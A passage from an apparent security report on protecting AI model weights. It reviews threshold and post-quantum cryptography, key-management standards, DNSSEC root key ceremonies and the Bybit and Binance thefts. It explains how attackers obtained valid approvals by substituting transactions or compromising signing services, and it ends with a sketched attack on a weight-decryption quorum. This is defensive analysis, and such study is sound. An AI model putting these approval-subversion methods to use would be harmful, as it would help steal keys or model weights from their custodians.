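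The US standards agency NIST has not yet standardised any of these methods. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, by Brandão and Peralta (2026), opened a public process in January to collect designs and reference material. Teams first preview their plans, then submit packages containing a specification, open-source code, measurements and notes on patents, and NIST will analyse the packages. Class N of the call covers threshold versions of algorithms that NIST specifies, and Class S covers everything else.

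By late November, according to NIST, teams had presented 60 preview write-ups in three rounds of 26, 10 and 24. NIST had not yet set deadlines for the packages. In Class N, 24 write-ups concern signatures, three concern symmetric algorithms and only two concern public-key encryption, so the methods a custodian of weights needs most have the fewest write-ups. One of the two encryption write-ups covers HQC, a post-quantum method, and the other covers public-key encryption through homomorphic encryption. Two of the three symmetric write-ups include threshold AES, which would let holders use an ordinary AES wrapping key while keeping it divided.

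### The difficulty with post-quantum schemes

Threshold ElGamal has the same weakness as Feldman's commitments. Pedersen's commitments can hide the secret during key generation, but the machines that save checkpoints still need the public key g^s to encrypt them. Anyone who computed its discrete logarithm, with a quantum computer or a better algorithm, could decrypt every checkpoint encrypted under that key. In December, NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, and Valsorda regards even the larger curve P-384 as only a stopgap.

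The standard replacements are hard to divide. Lattice-based schemes, which include NIST's ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for delivering keys, hide their secrets behind small random errors, and Shamir's arithmetic has no equivalent of "small". De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini (2026) explain two resulting problems for signatures in *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures*. A signer has to discard an attempt and start again if the attempt's size would reveal something about the key. When several parties sign together, they have already exchanged information about the attempts they discard, which can leak the key.

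The other problem comes from the Lagrange weights, which can be any size up to the modulus. A holder's share multiplied by such a weight is too large for a small random number to hide. An attacker who collects enough partial signatures from one holder, made with different groups of other holders, can solve a system of linear equations for the share.

De Sclavis and colleagues describe several ways around this. Adding more noise hides the shares but makes signatures larger. Random masks that cancel in the total also hide the shares, but make it harder to tell which holder cheated. Holders can also use copies of simple additive shares, as in the AES construction above. The number of shares grows quickly with the size of the group, but a 3-of-5 key needs only ten.

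Before ML-KEM decryption releases a key, it re-encrypts the recovered message and compares the result with the ciphertext, a check that involves hashing. Hashing does not preserve addition, so holders cannot hash their shares separately and add the results. They would have to compute the hash jointly, which is slow. Hash-based signatures, such as NIST's SLH-DSA, consist almost entirely of hashing.

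The version of DiSE that uses only AES keys avoids these difficulties. It needs no discrete logarithms or lattices, and five holders can manage its ten keys. Its messages must still travel over connections with post-quantum key exchange, because an eavesdropper who recorded them and later broke the connection's encryption could recover the data key.

### Separating approval from the signature scheme

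A developer can also leave the wrapping key whole in an HSM and make the approvals post-quantum instead. In *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, Porechna (2026) proposed such a design in July for cryptocurrency custody. Members approve an operation with ordinary signatures under any scheme and jointly produce a separate "threshold seal", so nobody has to divide a signing key. If a member moves from an elliptic-curve signature to ML-DSA, the others only need to register the new public key.

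The members prepare for each future operation by generating two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, through distributed key generation. Each member holds a share of both, and the HSM stores a public record of hash commitments to the shares. To approve an operation, the members hash its description into a number x. Each member computes a share of k₁x + k₂, reveals the shares it used and signs the whole message. The HSM checks that at least t members signed, that the revealed shares match the commitments and that nobody has used this pair before. It then interpolates the seal, k₁x + k₂, and carries out the operation, which for model weights would be unwrapping a data key.

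A thief who steals t signing keys would pass an ordinary quorum check but fail this one without the members' shares. The thief could still pass by using a pair of numbers on which those members have already approved something that the HSM has not yet accepted, because their shares of that pair are then public. Most of this protection seems to come from the commitments, because the HSM has no stored seal to compare with the one it interpolates. In effect, each member has a second, single-use credential, which helps only if the member stores it apart from the signing key. Sharing the numbers also lets members refresh unused shares, so a thief who steals too few of them has to start again.

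To prepare for 10,000 future operations in a group of 20, each member sends only about 12 MB. *QUASI* (2026) combines separate signatures from a quorum into one attestation, so it also avoids dividing a signing key.

Porechna acknowledges that the design gives no protection if someone bribes or coerces t members, and that the device enforcing the rule needs custom software. The HSM still holds the whole wrapping key, as in any quorum design.

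## What do key management standards require of several people?

A 3-of-5 threshold stops anyone with only two shares from recovering the key, but it doesn't stop one person from collecting three. Banks and government agencies handle that risk with written standards that specify who may hold a share, who must take part in an operation and what an auditor checks. The standards use two easily confused terms, split knowledge and dual control.

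### Split knowledge and dual control

Split knowledge means that no single person knows the whole key. NIST's glossary entry for *split knowledge* gives a strict definition and a looser one. The strict definition, from NIST's general guide to key management, requires that each share on its own gives no knowledge of the key, and that a set one share short of the number needed reveals nothing except possibly the key's length. The looser definition, from a glossary for US national security systems, requires only that separate people control the parts, so that "no one individual or team will know the whole data". Four people who each hold a quarter of a 256-bit key meet the looser definition but not the strict one.

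Dual control means that no one can carry out an operation alone. The payment card industry's definition, which the compliance service Securitm reproduces, requires two or more people to authenticate the use of a key or perform a key-management function. It also prohibits anyone from having access to another person's password, PIN or other means of authentication.

Dual control and split knowledge can each exist without the other. Suppose two security officers each have a printed copy of the wrapping key, and the only computer with the encrypted checkpoints is in a room that opens only with both their badges. This is dual control without split knowledge, because neither officer can decrypt a checkpoint alone, but each has the whole key. If someone copies the encrypted files out of the room, either officer can decrypt them without the other.

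Now suppose the developer splits the wrapping key by XOR and stores the two strings in the two officers' accounts on a company server. This provides split knowledge, since neither officer knows the key, but an administrator who can read both accounts can combine the strings and decrypt everything alone. An HSM that keeps the key whole and requires a quorum avoids both problems as long as the device is sound, because nobody knows any part of the key or can use it alone.

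NIST defines *dual authorization* as requiring the presence and actions of at least two authorised people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures". By that definition, a second approver who cannot tell a proper request from an improper one does not count, even if the software records two approvals.

### What US government standards require

NIST's guides are for federal agencies, and private companies may follow them voluntarily. None of these standards was written for model weights, so an AI developer would have to decide which of its keys to treat as the guides prescribe.

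The general guide is SP 800-57 Part 1. Revision 5, from 2020, is still the version to follow, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, because Revision 6 is only a draft. In that draft, *Recommendation for Key Management* by Barker and Barker (2025), no rule obliges an organisation to split a key. An organisation that chooses to do so must follow several rules:

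- Outside a certified cryptographic module, the key may exist only as shares. Rebuilding a wrapping key on an ordinary laptop would break this rule, even for a minute.
- One share too few must reveal nothing about the key except possibly its length. Barker and Barker explicitly reject joining two 64-bit pieces to make a 128-bit key.
- The shares must come from a certified module or another source that the US government has approved for national security information.
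- Each share must travel separately to its holder.

The draft by Barker and Barker also changes the definition of split knowledge. Revision 5 covers holders who use their shares separately without rebuilding the key, as in threshold decryption. The draft defines a split-knowledge procedure only as a way of establishing a key from shares. If the final version keeps that wording, an auditor could reasonably ask whether threshold decryption still counts as split knowledge.

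Barker and Barker call for three kinds of audit. Compliance audits, at the start and periodically afterwards, check that roles, procedures and key inventories match the policy. Periodic reassessments check whether the protections still work against new attacks. More frequent reviews compare the logs with what each person had permission to do. The draft requires any access to a plaintext key to be traceable to whoever had it, but for key shares it only recommends this. A developer should treat the recommendation as binding, because after a theft the log of who handled which share may be the only evidence that fewer than t shares leaked.

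NIST's *A Profile for U.S. Federal CKMS*, a companion document on federal key management systems, requires systems whose failure could do severe harm to support multiparty control over the keys that certificate authorities use to sign certificates. It recommends the same control for less critical systems and lists key splitting as one way to achieve it. The designer must state k and n for every function under multiparty control and give any known reason why k−1 parties cannot perform it. NIST also expresses particular concern about keys that protect other keys, as wrapping keys do, but it requires multiparty control only for certificate authorities' signing keys.

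The FIPS 140-3 standard applies to cryptographic modules such as HSMs. According to Barker and Barker's summary of its four levels, secret keys at Level 3 may enter or leave the module only in encrypted form, over a trusted channel (a protected link to the sender or receiver) or by split-knowledge procedures. Split knowledge is therefore optional, so a Level 3 certificate does not show a buyer that anyone has split a key.

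Level 3 also matters to a quorum because the module must identify each operator individually. A Level 2 module needs to check only an operator's role, so it might accept one person who logs in twice as an officer. Level 4 adds multi-factor authentication, but this doesn't ensure that a second person takes part, since one person can have both a password and a token. Accredited laboratories test the module before it receives a certificate, but they don't check whether its eventual owner has given three smartcards to the same employee.

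SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes control AC-3(2), which G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces. The control requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that the organisation lists. It has no effect until the organisation writes this list, which for model weights should include unwrapping a data key for a new destination, exporting or backing up the wrapping key, and changing who may approve. Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the mechanism. The accompanying discussion suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and warns that requiring two approvals is risky where safety depends on an immediate response.

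### What the payment card rules require

The payment card rules are more specific about people. Companies that store, process or transmit card data must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, when the council asked for comments on it in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

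Requirement 3.7.6 calls for split knowledge and dual control wherever staff manually handle unencrypted (cleartext) keys. WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations* reproduces the objective, which is that nobody may know a cleartext secret key or single-handedly carry out an operation on one. Splitting a key into two parts is not enough to meet the requirement.

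Assessors read the procedures and then interview staff "and/or" observe the process, according to the wording that Securitm reproduces. A company could pass this test without an assessor watching anyone combine shares. Assessors also examine access lists to check that as few custodians as possible can reach cleartext components, and they verify that wrapping keys are at least as strong as the data keys and stored separately from them, as AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* explains.

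Companies that process card PINs have a separate standard, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures* (2021). One of its rules addresses the administrator who could read both officers' accounts. The rule, as reproduced in Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*, bars a person with access to one share from having access to enough others to reach the threshold, or to the media that hold those shares. Under a 3-of-5 scheme, one person could have two shares without breaking this rule, but a thief would then need to corrupt only that person and one other.

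The standard applies the same logic to transport. Shares sufficient to form the key must not travel by the same communication channel. An HSM shipped with keys already loaded must require dual control before it becomes operational, and whatever enables it must travel by a different channel. A developer could apply this rule when sending an HSM with a wrapping key to a new data centre, so that a courier who stole the device could not use the key.

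The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PTS PIN Security Requirements FAQs* (2021) allow an acquirer (a bank that handles merchants' card payments) to use HSMs in the cloud, but the acquirer must still ensure that the provider meets the requirements for managing them. The council has since revised its standard for HSMs to cover rented devices and remote administration. In 2026 it published its first separate standard for managing keys, Key Management Operations v1.0. According to usd's *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026), the council created the new standard because rules built around particular hardware did not fit cloud HSMs and distributed operations well.

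### How products carry this out

HSM makers commonly split a secret across a set of smartcards or tokens held by different officers. The officers insert their cards one after another and enter their PINs, and the device reassembles the secret inside its casing. Thales mostly uses such secrets for logins and copying, but in Entrust's nShield HSMs a card set can protect an individual key. Depending on how the set is configured, the key works only while the last card is in the reader, or it keeps working after the officers remove their cards. In the second case, the officers authorise a session, and whoever controls the connected computer can then use the key many times.

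Secrets servers, which store passwords and keys for other software, use a quorum in a similar way. HashiCorp's Vault starts in a sealed state, with its stored data encrypted. By default, Vault splits the key that unlocks its data keys into five Shamir shares and needs three to rebuild it. Once three operators have each submitted a share, the server rebuilds the key in memory and answers any request its access policy allows, until someone seals or restarts it. The operators approve the server's start but don't see the requests that follow. Many companies configure Vault to unseal itself through a cloud key service, so that it can restart without the operators.

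Amazon's CloudHSM can instead require a quorum for each operation. For example, if a wrapping key needs three approvals, an engineer who wants to restore last month's checkpoint would have to get those approvals first.

1. The engineer logs in and requests an approval token from the HSM.
2. The engineer sends the token to the approvers with the checkpoint's identifier, the destination machine and the reason.
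3. Three approvers check the request, and each signs the token with a private key that only that approver has.
4. The engineer submits the unwrap command, the wrapped data key and the signed token.
5. The HSM verifies the signatures against the approvers' registered public keys, checks that there are enough of them and unwraps the data key.

The unwrapped data key is now a new key inside the HSM, with its own quorum value. The engineer still has to export it, encrypted to the destination machine. If the engineer can set that quorum value to require no approvals, they may be able to export the key to a machine the approvers didn't intend.

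For the approvers' check in step 3 to be effective, the token must also identify the wrapped key submitted in step 4. Otherwise, the engineer can describe one checkpoint to the approvers and decrypt another. Registering new approvers' public keys must require a quorum too, because anyone who could do it alone could register three invented people and use their keys to form a quorum.

### Which assumptions hold for model weights

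The rules work best for a few important keys. Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.10*, a copy of guidance for US defence contractors, treats manual procedures as suitable for a small number of keys and automation as necessary for more. If a developer uses one wrapping key for all its checkpoints, manual procedures suit that key but not the data keys, because a training run that saves every ten minutes creates at least 144 data keys a day.

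The payment card rules leave a gap when a developer borrows them, because Requirement 3.7.6 applies only to manual operations on cleartext keys. If a key service automatically sends data keys to any machine with the right credentials, no person handles a key, and the requirement does not apply. A developer could split the wrapping key among five trained officers and comply fully, yet a thief with one stolen service account could still fetch the data key for every checkpoint. Dual authorization under SP 800-53 could close the gap, but only if the developer includes the release of data keys in its list of actions that require two people's approval.

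The standards assume that keys are rarely used, and of their assumptions this one fits AI model weights least well. People seldom create, back up or recover a wrapping key, so a developer can gather several officers each time, as the custodians of the internet's root signing key gather for their ceremonies. But loading a model is routine. If a thousand machines each reload their weights once a week, the key service receives about six requests an hour, day and night, and a quorum of three would have to give 18 approvals an hour. People who approve requests at that rate soon stop reading them, so they no longer meet NIST's definition of dual authorization. Quorums of people therefore suit exports, recoveries and policy changes better than everyday loading.

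A developer can train its custodians as well as a bank can, but they can check less for themselves. A bank's custodian who carries a share to an HSM can inspect the device and its seals. An approver of a checkpoint request sees only a file identifier and the name of a machine in a distant data centre, and even a well-trained approver can't tell from these what software the machine is running. To detect an improper request, the approver needs evidence from the machine itself.

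The standards also assume that an organisation can recover from a compromise by changing keys. Barker and Barker require it to revoke every compromised key and replace the affected keys where needed, and they recommend an immediate damage assessment if sensitive information is affected. A bank can make stolen cards and PINs worthless by reissuing them, but a developer who changes a wrapping key protects only future checkpoints. Anyone with the old key can still decrypt stolen copies of earlier checkpoints.

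## What do root key ceremonies show about running a quorum for years?

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect forged answers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020) describes a chain of trust that starts at the root zone, the list that points to .com, .org and every other top-level domain. The company Verisign signs the root zone with one key. A second key, the root key signing key, signs only the short list of public keys that resolvers should accept for the root. Someone who stole this second key could add their own key to the list of accepted keys and forge answers for any name. Resolvers worldwide store the public half of the root key signing key, so replacing it in a hurry would break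 lookups for many users.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, uses the root key about four times a year, at ceremonies run by its IANA staff.

### A ceremony step by step

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records a root key ceremony held on 12 August in El Segundo, California. IANA scheduled four hours for it and kept the next day free in case something went wrong. The main task was to sign Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for such a signing: an administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, three crypto officers and a system administrator.

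1. The administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together, because neither may go in alone, and escort the officers and safe controllers.
2. One safe controller opens the safe that contains the HSMs. The other opens a second safe, which contains a locked deposit box for each crypto officer. Neither controller may hold the combinations to both safes.
3. Each officer opens a box with their own key and the administrator's guard key, and takes out a smartcard in a sealed bag.
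4. The three officers insert their cards one at a time to activate the HSM.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's request from portable media. Either the software checks that the request follows on from the previous one, or a Verisign representative reads out its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, for the others to compare.
6. The HSM signs the request. The administrator exports the signatures and switches the HSM off.
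7. The participants seal the cards and equipment in new bags and return them to the safes.

External witnesses, including an auditor, attest that everyone followed the procedure. IANA also broadcast the August ceremony live. It later published the planned script, the script as annotated on the day, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system.

One ceremony produces enough signatures for three months. The quarter is divided into nine ten-day slots, and each slot's signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next one.

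### What the officers' cards protect

Each site, including the second one in Culpeper, Virginia, has its own seven crypto officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's officers to activate an HSM and to stay while it is active. The officers come from the internet's technical community and may not be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign.

Each HSM holds the whole root key, and the cards do not contain pieces of it. The safes provide physical security around this quorum design. The officers' PIN adds no protection, because the policy sets it to 11223344 for every card and IANA publishes the policy. In principle, the administrator, an internal witness and the two safe controllers could drill open three deposit boxes and use the cards without any officer.

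Drilled boxes, torn bags and gaps in the recordings would show that they had done so. The officers therefore protect the key mainly against secret use, and the policy calls undetected theft or unauthorised use "completely unacceptable". Detection is valuable for a root key because ICANN can replace the key and have resolvers reject the old one. It is less useful for model weights because a developer cannot take back stolen copies.

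IANA does split the master key that encrypts backups of the root key. It divides this master key among seven recovery share holders, any five of whom can rebuild it. The holders are also outsiders, and they keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places near their homes. Five corrupt holders could not recover the root key from their shares alone, because the encrypted backups are in the safes at the two sites.

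Once a year, each holder must prove that they still have their share. With a 5-of-7 threshold, two shares can be lost without harm, but then all five remaining holders are needed. The yearly check reveals the first loss while there is still a spare. If IANA can't establish that nobody tampered with a returned share, the procedure requires treating it as compromised.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

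On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony was due, staff doing routine maintenance in El Segundo could not open one of the safes. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told participants that IANA might move the ceremony to the duplicate site in Virginia. IANA instead hired a locksmith to drill out the lock, as The Register (2020) reported. The work lasted from Friday morning until Saturday afternoon, when Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, announced that the safe was open.

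The ceremony took place four days late. Existing signatures covered the root zone in the meantime, so internet users were unaffected. According to slides IANA (2020) presented that June, the more pressing problem was that the officers might have to fly home before they finished. A quorum of volunteers from several continents is hard to reassemble, so a broken lock could have delayed the ceremony by weeks.

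Two months later, the pandemic made travel impossible for most officers. Damas (2020) noted that the signatures made in February would last only until the end of June. IANA had proposed a series of fallbacks, the last of which was for staff to use three absent officers' cards, opening the boxes with keys the officers had sent in or by drilling. Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

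IANA nevertheless adopted the milder version. It moved the April ceremony from Virginia to El Segundo, near ICANN's headquarters, and four officers sent their deposit-box keys to staff who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The El Segundo officers lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, Domain Incite reported. The HSM still received the cards it needed, but ICANN's staff now controlled all of them. The broadcast and the officers' consent had to provide the assurance that normally comes from the officers being present.

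IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that the staff also signed for three quarters at once, which postponed the next deadline to the end of March 2021. Signing in advance is risky because if one of Verisign's keys leaked, a thief could exploit any signature already issued for it until that signature expired. The policy therefore normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. Two weeks before the ceremony, IANA revised the policy to allow an exception if both operators and their executives agree. Under the exception, IANA stores the later signatures securely and hands them over only when they come within the limit.

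None of this counted against IANA in its audits. IANA (2026) reported its sixteenth consecutive root key audit without an exception, a run that includes 2020. Auditors compare what staff did with the written rules, and IANA had amended those rules before acting. Small departures from a ceremony's script are common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, described the fifty-seventh ceremony as the first in two years with no departures.

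### Replacing the hardware and the key

A long-lived key can outlast the manufacturer's support for its HSM. When ICANN learned that its supplier would stop producing the model it used, it chose a Thales device as the replacement (ICANN, *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement*, 2024). ICANN had already generated a root key on the old hardware in 2023. That key would have outlived the hardware's supported life, so ICANN retired it and generated another on the new devices in 2024 (Wessels and Arends, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, 2026).

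IANA also had to change its certification rules to use the new supplier. It had relied on HSMs certified to Level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard, but few were still available. It now also accepts Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, which gives it more suppliers to choose from, according to ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). The Thales devices use a different master key for backups, and IANA again splits this key 5-of-7. A developer planning to keep a wrapping key for a decade should expect to change suppliers and replace the devices, backups and recovery shares.

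Changing the root key itself has taken longer than planned. ICANN scheduled the first change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because signals from resolvers suggested that some did not yet have the new key. Many of those signals turned out to be unreliable. The change went ahead in October 2018. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that it caused no major problems for end users. ICANN then meant to change the key every three years, but the pandemic and the hardware replacement stretched the interval to eight.

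The second change took place on 11 October 2026. ICANN had published the new key 21 months earlier so that resolvers could learn to trust it. At the August ceremony, IANA prepared signatures for going ahead, delaying and backing out, so Verisign could have returned to the old key without waiting for a quorum to assemble if the change had failed. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch went as planned, although ICANN was still assessing reports that the switch had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, after which it can no longer return to that key.

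### Certificate authorities and DigiNotar

Certificate authorities hold similar ceremonies. These companies sign certificates stating that a public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers accept a certificate if it leads back to a root key they trust. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, requires an authority to follow a written script when generating its root key, and either have a qualified auditor watch the whole process or record it on video. At least two trusted employees must back up or recover the key together in a secure place. Auditors also examine the authority regularly.

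However, an authority must issue certificates every day, so it uses the root key to sign subordinate keys that online servers can use. In 2011, an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to issue fraudulent certificates. Attackers used one for Google's domains to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

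Neither careful key generation nor an HSM prevents this kind of attack, since an HSM signs whatever an authorised server submits. Thieves have used the same weakness to steal cryptocurrency. The root ceremony is better protected because its participants check the request as well as the people present. They cannot tell by looking whether the keys in the file are Verisign's, so they rely on a chain of earlier requests or on someone whose voice they recognise reading out the hash. Approvers of a checkpoint decryption could similarly confirm the request with the responsible engineer over a separate channel, which would stop an intruder who had taken over only the request system.

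### What carries over to model weights

Developers can copy most of the root key ceremony when they create and back up a wrapping key. One particularly useful rule is that IANA may not put a new root key into service until its backups have arrived safely at every site. If a courier loses track of a backup, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. A developer following this rule would encrypt no checkpoint under a new wrapping key until every backup and share was in place. Discarding the key at that stage would waste a day's work, whereas discovering the problem a year later could mean that a year's checkpoints were exposed.

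IANA's recovery plans, which are also worth copying, specify in advance who may force open a safe, who must watch and what to do if an officer loses a key. When IANA sets up a new HSM, staff load the root key from backup and sign a duplicate request with it, which tests both the backup and the officers' cards. A developer could test its own backups by restoring the wrapping key to a spare HSM and unwrapping the data key of an unimportant file.

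A wrapping key needs more protection against loss than the root key does. If every copy of the root key is lost, IANA's policy is to generate a new one and get resolvers to trust it. This would be disruptive, but the root zone's contents would survive. If a developer loses every copy of its wrapping key, a new one will not open the old checkpoints. IANA also destroys old root keys after a short retention period, while a developer must keep an old wrapping key for as long as it needs any data key still wrapped under it.

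The ceremonies' timetable does not suit model weights, because loading a model is routine. During the pandemic, ICANN could prepare nine months of signatures at modest risk, because each one approves a particular list of keys and is valid for only 21 days. A developer cannot prepare decryptions in advance at similar risk, because releasing nine months of data keys would put them on machines where an intruder could copy them, and the keys do not expire.

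The root ceremony's output is public by design, so IANA loses little by letting anyone watch the proceedings. A developer could show outside witnesses the script, the seals and the list of approvers, but it would have to keep the data key off the cameras and out of the logs.

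## How have thieves obtained valid approvals without stealing keys?

Owners of large cryptocurrency holdings guard them much as a developer might guard a wrapping key. In a multisignature wallet, each transaction needs several signatures made with separate keys. In multi-party computation (MPC) custody, several machines hold shares of one key and jointly produce one signature. Either way, a thief with a single key or share can't move the coins. Yet in the largest thefts of 2025 and 2026, thieves took billions of dollars, apparently without stealing any keys, by getting legitimate signers to sign transactions the owners never intended.

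These thefts are unusually well documented because the blockchain, a public ledger, records when each transfer happened, which instruction caused it and where the coins went. The day after thieves emptied wallets at the exchange Binance, Tomlin (2026) used the ledger to explain part of their method in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*.

### Bybit, February 2025

The exchange Bybit kept much of its ether, Ethereum's currency, in a cold wallet, whose signing keys stay offline. A transaction needed signatures from at least three people. The signers managed the wallet through a web page run by another company, Safe, and the thieves attacked that page. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs most of the attack from the altered code, which was publicly accessible.

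1. Early in February, the thieves tricked a Safe developer and took over the developer's computer. They stole temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account and worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.
2. On 19 February, by the account in *RiskTagger* (2025), they altered the code that Safe's site sends to its users' browsers. The page worked normally except when Bybit was about to approve a transaction from its cold wallet.
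3. On 21 February, Bybit's signers began a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. When a signer went to approve it, the code saved a copy of the real transaction and sent a different one to the signer's wallet for signature.
4. After the signature, the code put the real transaction back, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
5. Once they had three signatures, the thieves submitted the substitute transaction themselves. The signatures were valid, so the blockchain executed it.

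The substitute transaction that the three people signed moved no money, but it gave the thieves control of Bybit's wallet. The wallet was a program on the blockchain, and one of its storage slots held the address of the code it ran. The transaction called a function in a program that the thieves had written. The function was named "transfer" and the amount was zero, but it overwrote that slot with the address of the thieves' code. The thieves could then empty the wallet without any more signatures. They took 401,347 ether and other tokens, worth about $1.5 billion according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

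Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's page showed the signers the transfer they expected. The signers' hardware wallets (small devices that hold the signing keys) could have shown them the difference, but not clearly. Depending on the model, the device would have displayed the substitute as fields of unreadable data or prompted for approval without showing the contents. The most important change was in a field called "operation", which changed from 0, an ordinary call, to 1, which lets another program's code run with the authority of Bybit's wallet. Even a signer who noticed might have approved, because Bybit had made a genuine transaction of that type on 14 January.

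Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers approved the messages without checking them carefully. Most people would struggle to do better with such a display. *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, a 2026 paper on wallet interfaces, reports a study of how users interpret raw signature data, which found both misunderstanding and misplaced confidence.

Safe has since made its server reject a proposed transaction that doesn't match its signature. That check would have caught the mismatch in step 4. But thieves who control the page can also change what it displays, so they could submit the substitute transaction to the server undisguised and still show the signers a transfer. Rivas and colleagues suggest more robust remedies. A wallet program written for Bybit's needs could have allowed only plain transfers, so that no transaction could replace the wallet's code and signers could read what they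 were signing. A separate internal service could also have checked each transaction against fixed rules.

### Binance, October 2026

Binance lost more than four times as much from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw at any hour. Its largest Ethereum wallet had processed more than 31 million transactions. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges let these wallets pay out without a person approving each transaction. The thieves therefore had no human signers to deceive, but they needed access to a system that could request signatures.

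The thieves took five months to get that access, according to the post-mortem Binance published on 3 November. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool found through a search engine. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the thieves had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, followed by a coding test containing malware that Binance's security software missed.

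On 20 October, the thieves used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet developers. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the internal service that signs withdrawals. The service signed the withdrawals, and within four minutes 233 million units of the XRP cryptocurrency had left five hot wallets. Binance noticed the large transfers and began to investigate, but the thieves then took $1.4 billion in bitcoin (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*).

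The most damaging signature, as at Bybit, gave away control of a wallet instead of moving coins. Since 2025, an Ethereum wallet has been able to sign an authorisation to follow a particular program's instructions. The authorisation must carry the wallet's current transaction number, which kept changing because customers were constantly withdrawing. Donnelly found that the thieves got Binance's system to sign fifty authorisations with consecutive numbers, and one matched. Less than four minutes later, a single transaction took about $2.53 billion from the wallet.

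Replacing the wallet's key would not have cancelled that authorisation, which stays in force until the same key signs another one. By its own account, which Greig relays, Binance lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access and authorisations. The unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The total loss was $6.34 billion, of which Binance and other companies had frozen about $2.85 billion by 3 November.

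Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued within hours of the theft, reported that the company had found no evidence of a leaked private key. Neither Greig nor Constantin mentions a threshold scheme, so the theft is not evidence that one failed. The theft resembles the DigiNotar break-in, in which the intruder also used a system that had permission to sign.

### Why more signers may not help

Splitting a key protects the key, but it doesn't ensure that the requests its holders approve are what they appear to be. Bybit's wallet worked as designed, and nobody could move the coins without three signatures. But all three signers relied on the same web page to learn what they were signing.

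Suppose each of three signers would miss a false request one time in ten. If they check it independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all look at the same falsified page, signers after the first add almost no protection, however many there are. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) point out in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that a threshold-signing quorum can endorse a malicious request if every member trusts the same compromised approval service.

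A protocol proposed in response to the Binance theft keeps the evidence that a customer wants a transaction separate from the system that prepares it. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, currency and network to an independent service, which signs a record of these details and sends it directly to the signers. The exchange's ordinary servers then propose a transaction. At least one honest member of every possible quorum must decode the exact bytes to be signed and compare their effects with the customer's record. If any effect is unknown or doesn't match, the signers refuse to sign. Each record can be used only once, and ordinary withdrawal requests cannot change who controls a wallet.

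In tests with made-up transactions, a simplified version rejected all 1,200 false requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. When Syed and colleagues removed seven of the checks one at a time, a request designed to exploit the gap got through each time. These results show that the program follows its rules and that those checks are not redundant. They provide little evidence of how it would fare against real thieves, since it had no actual signing quorum and did not decode real transactions.

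### What should an approver of a decryption check?

In a Bybit-style attack on model weights, an engineer asks to load an old checkpoint for an evaluation, and three approvers see the request on an internal web page. An intruder who controls the page sends their devices a different token to sign, which names the company's best model and gives the intruder's public key as the destination. The HSM verifies three genuine signatures and releases the data key, encrypted so that only the intruder can read it, and the log shows three valid approvals.

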